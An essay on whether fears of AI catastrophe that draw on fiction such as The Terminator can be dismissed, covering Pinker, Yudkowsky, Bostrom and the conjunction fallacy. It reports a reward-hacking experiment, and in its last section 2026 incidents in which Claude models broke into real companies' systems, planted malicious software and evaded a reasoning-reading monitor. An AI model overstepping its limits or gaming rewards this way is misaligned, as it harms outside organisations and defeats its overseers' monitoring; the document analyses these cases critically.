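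Adding good stories is easier than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues found that their documents reduced average scores on general ability tests by only two to four percentage points. One organisation received $5,000 to explore starting a publishing house for hopeful AI fiction. The critic of Anthropic expects many such stories to be naive, because a realistic good future with AI is hard to imagine. The students in Budapest had the same difficulty, though a story about one AI that politely accepts a shutdown doesn't require the writer to imagine a utopia.

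Post-training has produced the strongest results so far on Anthropic's own tests. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations similar to those in the tests, the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A far smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advises people about their own ethical dilemmas, did at least as well. These conversations resembled the tests much less, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

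None of this addresses misalignment that begins in post-training. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating. Claude cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The company solved this by telling Claude that cheating was allowed in those tasks. Pretraining may have taught Claude what bad people are like, but Anthropic's training rewarded the cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a model on synthetic documents did not protect it against this kind of misalignment.

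Some people concluded from Anthropic's statement that writing about dangerous AI makes AI more dangerous and that writers should stop. But the existing stories would remain online even if nobody wrote another, and AI companies decide which text to use and how to train on it, so a company that believes *The Terminator* is bad for its models can leave out the script.

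## Does an idea's origin in fiction count against it?

Sceptics often argue that people fear AI because of stories such as *The Terminator*, and that the fear therefore deserves little weight. Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. People expect an AI catastrophe because they have absorbed stories about one.
2. Writers choose what happens in a story for its drama, not its likelihood.
3. A belief that comes from such a source, and has no other support, deserves little trust.
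4. The expectation of an AI catastrophe has no other support.
5. So people should discount it.

Sceptics seldom state the claim that nothing else supports the expectation, but the argument fails without it.

### Versions of the argument

In a 2014 article about the film *Transcendence*, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and others warned that the creation of AI might be the last big event in human history. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* dismissed this as "retelling an age-old science fiction creation myth", a very short version of the argument that an idea's origin in fiction counts against it.

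The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a much fuller version in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He calls the robot uprising a myth, and traces the newer worry about machines that take orders too literally to the genie and King Midas. But his case doesn't depend on where these ideas came from. He argues that intelligence is different from wanting something, and that people seek to dominate one another because they evolved by natural selection, whereas AI systems did not. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes the same point about evolution. Pinker adds that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would hardly put it in charge of everything without testing it.

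Pinker thus tries to show that the reasons for the fear are bad, and uses the stories to explain why people believe it anyway. That is a fair way to argue, but the stories then add very little support to his case. If his reasons fail, the history of genies can't make up for them. The point about evolution is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to crave power, but a weaker one to the argument that a system with almost any goal has some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

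In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang proposed a different source for the fear. He argued that technology executives who imagine a machine wrecking the world in pursuit of a single goal are really describing their own companies. Some of them may well have got the idea that way, but that hardly shows they are wrong. If a company can pursue a goal this destructively even though its employees have consciences, a machine without a conscience might do the same.

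Falk (2020), a literary scholar, uses the name "Frankenstein Syndrome" in *Artificial Stupidity* for the fear that AI will become superhuman and escape control. He traces this fear to Shelley's novel and cites the box-office success of Marvel films with superintelligent villains as one measure of its influence on the public. He accepts that superintelligence is possible, and objects mainly that the idea distracts people from the unintelligent systems already in use.

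Oancea (2025), in *Frankenstein or Pygmalion?*, goes back further, to an inherited pattern of creations that rebel against their creators, beginning with Lucifer. She proposes that people see AI as a threat only when it challenges their idea of what a human is. Her evidence is a close reading of Shelley, Ovid and Philip K. Dick, plus answers from two chatbots, so it can't show what causes anyone's fear. People can also worry that criminals will use AI to empty their bank accounts without having any view about human uniqueness.

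Oancea's other main example, Ovid's story of Pygmalion, also makes the explanation less convincing. Pygmalion, a sculptor, falls in love with his statue, Venus brings it to life, and he marries it. If people have inherited this story as well as *Frankenstein*, something else must explain why they apply the frightening story to AI. Oancea's answer is that the statue never competes with Pygmalion. But whether AI will compete with people, and win, is a question about AI rather than literature.

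### When a belief's origin matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it, is called the genetic fallacy. The German chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming about a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accept the ring structure because it explains how benzene behaves, and they don't count its reported origin in a dream against it.

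The origin of a belief does matter when it is the only reason for holding the belief and would have produced it whether or not the belief was true. Suppose someone thinks a quiet seaside town is dangerous because a television detective works there. The scriptwriters needed a murder every week however safe the real town was, so the viewer has learned nothing about how dangerous it is. The same is true of the woman in Florida who based her opposition to military AI on Hollywood films.

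Even then, the viewer should only remove the programme's effect on their belief. If they would have put the chance of being robbed in the town at 5% without the programme, and now put it at 30%, they should go back to 5%, not to zero, because a detective series set in a town is not evidence that the town is safe.

So the sceptic's argument can work against someone whose only reason for worrying about AI is films, but not against someone who has worked through the case for AI risk and finds it convincing. It also can't show that the case is wrong. It's unclear how many people worry only because of films. The surveys and experiments on science fiction found small and inconsistent effects on opinion, and Russell says he was already worried before he saw *Transcendence*.

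The tactic works equally well against sceptics. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collects the insults they have aimed at people who worry about AI, including "Terminator-like fantasies" and "Frankenstein complex". He suggests that many AI researchers are sceptical because their salaries and reputations depend on AI. That dependence is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them, just as an origin in fiction doesn't refute worries about AI.

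### Treating a film as a precedent

The best-known warning against learning about AI from films comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. He coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, and developed the idea in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007). He wrote that whenever he tried to introduce advanced AI, more than half of his listeners immediately brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov.

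Yudkowsky thought these people treated the films more like history than prophecy, as if the war had happened on another planet and people on this one could learn from it. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. He caught himself treating fiction as history too. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of someone who did not exist.

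A forecaster can give probabilities for several outcomes, but a novelist has to pick one. Yudkowsky parodies a story that doesn't pick, in which the hero boards an alien ship with a weapon in his hand that is a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Readers of a novel tend to argue about whether the future it describes will come true, and forget to ask why they are considering that future rather than another.

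He puts this in terms of bits, where each bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim. Suppose a very specific future, such as machines keeping people in pods, has so many alternatives that its odds start at one to 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence, the odds are one to four, or a 20% chance. Seven more bits make them 32 to one in favour, or about 97%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the idea worth discussing. Someone who opens the conversation with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" is discussing the idea without that evidence, because a film suggested it.

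The weakest part of the essay is Yudkowsky's claim about how much films distort viewers' judgment. He reasoned that if glimpsing a single word can shift people's estimates, a two-hour film must shift them far more. Some of the psychological research on such effects has since failed to replicate, and later studies of science fiction viewers don't show the large effects he expected. His logical point still holds, because a scene in a film is not evidence about real machines even if it doesn't sway most viewers.

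### Why detail persuades

Vivid detail can mislead even forecasters. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked the other how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. But the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because relations are suspended in every case where both happen.

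Here is the same effect in an AI story. The numbers are invented, and each is the probability of a new detail given all the details above it.

| Scenario | Chance of the detail | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system causes a disaster that kills millions | | 10% |
| It is a military system | 30% | 3% |
| It attacks because its operators try to switch it off | 40% | 1.2% |
| It uses nuclear missiles | 50% | 0.6% |
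| A band of survivors eventually defeats it | 20% | 0.12% |

The last line is roughly the plot of *The Terminator*. It is easier to picture than the first line but more than eighty times less likely. This is a problem both for people who fear AI because of the film and for people who think ridiculing the film shows there is no danger. Even proving the whole story impossible would lower the chance of a disaster only from 10% to about 9.9%.

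Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, adds that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If there were seven independent routes to extinction, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 52%. But if every route required the same breakthrough, and that breakthrough had a 10% chance, the total could not exceed 10% however many routes there were. Many stories about AI depend on the same breakthrough, a system that can outwit everyone.

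A commenter on *Burdensome Details*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, defended the forecasters in Istanbul by arguing that those who read about Poland had learned of a plausible way for relations to break down. The others may not have thought of it, so those who had could reasonably give a higher figure. This defence is reasonable, since no forecaster saw both questions and so none contradicted themselves. But someone who learns of a new way for something to happen should also raise their estimate that it will happen at all, and keep that estimate at least as high as the one for the specific scenario. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination, but objected to using them as the main way of judging probability.

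### Heroes with screwdrivers

Nick Bostrom named the good-story bias, the tendency to overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). He suggested that films rarely show humanity going extinct without warning. That ending may be much more likely than a heroic victory over robot warriors, but few people would pay to watch it.

People learn from stories that machines rebel, but also that the machine will reveal its intentions, that the hero will find its weakness in time, and that somebody will survive. Sceptics usually mention only the first lesson. The others are reassuring, and the screenwriters had no better evidence for them than for the rebellion.

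Pinker, for example, writes that the real world gets in the way of many digital apocalypses, and illustrates this with HAL, the computer in *2001*, which an astronaut disables with a screwdriver. He is probably joking, and he also quotes a serious argument that a self-improving machine would need chip factories, power stations and imported materials. But HAL's defeat is fictional evidence too, since Kubrick and his co-writer chose that outcome.

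Bostrom thought that correcting for the bias would "possibly" raise the estimate of total risk. Suppose someone gives a robot war an 8% chance and a quiet extinction 1%, for a total of 9%. After considering the bias, they might lower the war to 2% and raise the quiet extinction to 4%, which brings the total down to 6%. If they raised the quiet extinction to 10% instead, the total would be 12%. The bias is a reason to move probability from exciting futures to boring ones, but it doesn't determine how much to move.

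### Stories as thought experiments

Philosophers and scientists also reason from invented cases, and their results are no less respected for it. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than either stone alone because it is heavier. The contradiction is clear without an experiment, so it doesn't matter that the stones are imaginary.

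Some stories contain reasoning that doesn't depend on their characters or plot. A reader can leave out the inventor and his unhappy neighbours in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" and still see that a rule to guard people from harm might lead a machine to resist correction. Victor's reasoning in Orkney can also be separated from the novel, which is why two scientists could turn it into equations. By contrast, "Skynet attacked its makers, so a real system would" has no support apart from a fictional event.

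A story that passes this test can show that something is possible or that a safety rule has a gap, but not how often the gap would matter, because the author chose to make it matter. Asimov put his robots in situations where the Three Laws fail, and readers can't tell how long the robots worked without trouble in between.

Falk thinks fiction can also free people from one story by offering others, though he accepts that it can't give engineers concrete advice. He recommends Spenser and Swift to counter Shelley's influence. Yudkowsky fears that borrowed stories instead stop people from using their own imaginations. Falk's argument would have the same weakness as those based on Shelley if he relied on the older writers as evidence, since Spenser wasn't forecasting either. He is more persuasive because he also examines a real image-recognition program, which sorts every picture into one of a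 thousand categories and can't detect when none of them applies.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Falk's complaint about distraction is common. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, also holds that people overestimate the danger of AI wiping out humanity and badly underestimate existing harms, such as the loss of privacy, deepfakes and the scoring of citizens. Neither Falk nor Spiegel tests whether worrying about extinction makes people neglect existing harms, or the reverse.

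*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. People already worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with Falk's view that superintelligence dominates the public imagination.

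This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It is less informative about institutions. A parliamentary committee has fixed hours and a foundation has a fixed budget, so extinction could crowd out other subjects there even if it distracts no voters. The participants also read headlines once, rather than seeing films over decades. Even if the complaint were right, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction, not to think it unlikely.

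### The break-ins of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. These incidents are a useful test of the sceptic's argument because they are real but sound like the start of a film.

In each test, a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a target machine in an invented scenario. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a replica of the entire internet, and attacked. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but it usually carried on when Anthropic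 re-ran the episode from earlier points.

Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It put harmful software in a public repository that programmers rely on. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that everything was a simulation, but other copies of the model were much more likely to take the same evidence as real when they saw it one piece at a time, without the surrounding task. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found the models reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no sign that they hid anything, worked together, or had any goal beyond finishing the exercise.

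People quickly turned these events into stories. TechSpot reported that the models "went rogue". Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had described a similar case at OpenAI as a story about containment more than about an attacker, and he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's case in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. Anthropic at first took a similar view and mainly blamed operational failures. It changed its mind after closer study and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

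The plot of *Frankenstein* fits badly. A maker did lose control of a capable creation and found out only later by searching old transcripts, which is a little like Victor's inattention. But the models had no grievance and were doing their assigned tasks. "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is closer, although the enchanted broom, unlike the models, has no evidence to misread. *WarGames* is closer still, because its computer can't tell a simulated war from a real one. The biased reasoning resembles Victor's rather than the creature's, since Victor is the one who argues himself into what he already wants to do. Falk's idea of a machine that has the right concepts and misapplies them describes Opus 4.7 better than any of these stories.

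Each comparison captures something, but none helps predict what the next model will do. At the end of *WarGames*, the computer learns that nobody can win a nuclear war and gives up. To see how actual models behave, Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how far these results carry over to the real world, but they are still the right kind of evidence for predicting what a model will do.

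The incidents also bear on the claim that only fiction supports the fear. Pinker thought people would test a powerful system before trusting it. Anthropic tested its models, but the tests did not reveal how serious the problem was. One of its monitoring systems flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to classify the attack as a simulation. Pinker also wrote that a machine without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat", but the people whose systems installed the software unknowingly cooperated.

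Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for money to pay for the number. This is a small example of a system seeking resources for an ordinary goal. It falls far short of an extinction threat, because the model sought no more than the task required, and Anthropic believes its usual safeguards would have stopped all three of the incidents it studied in depth.
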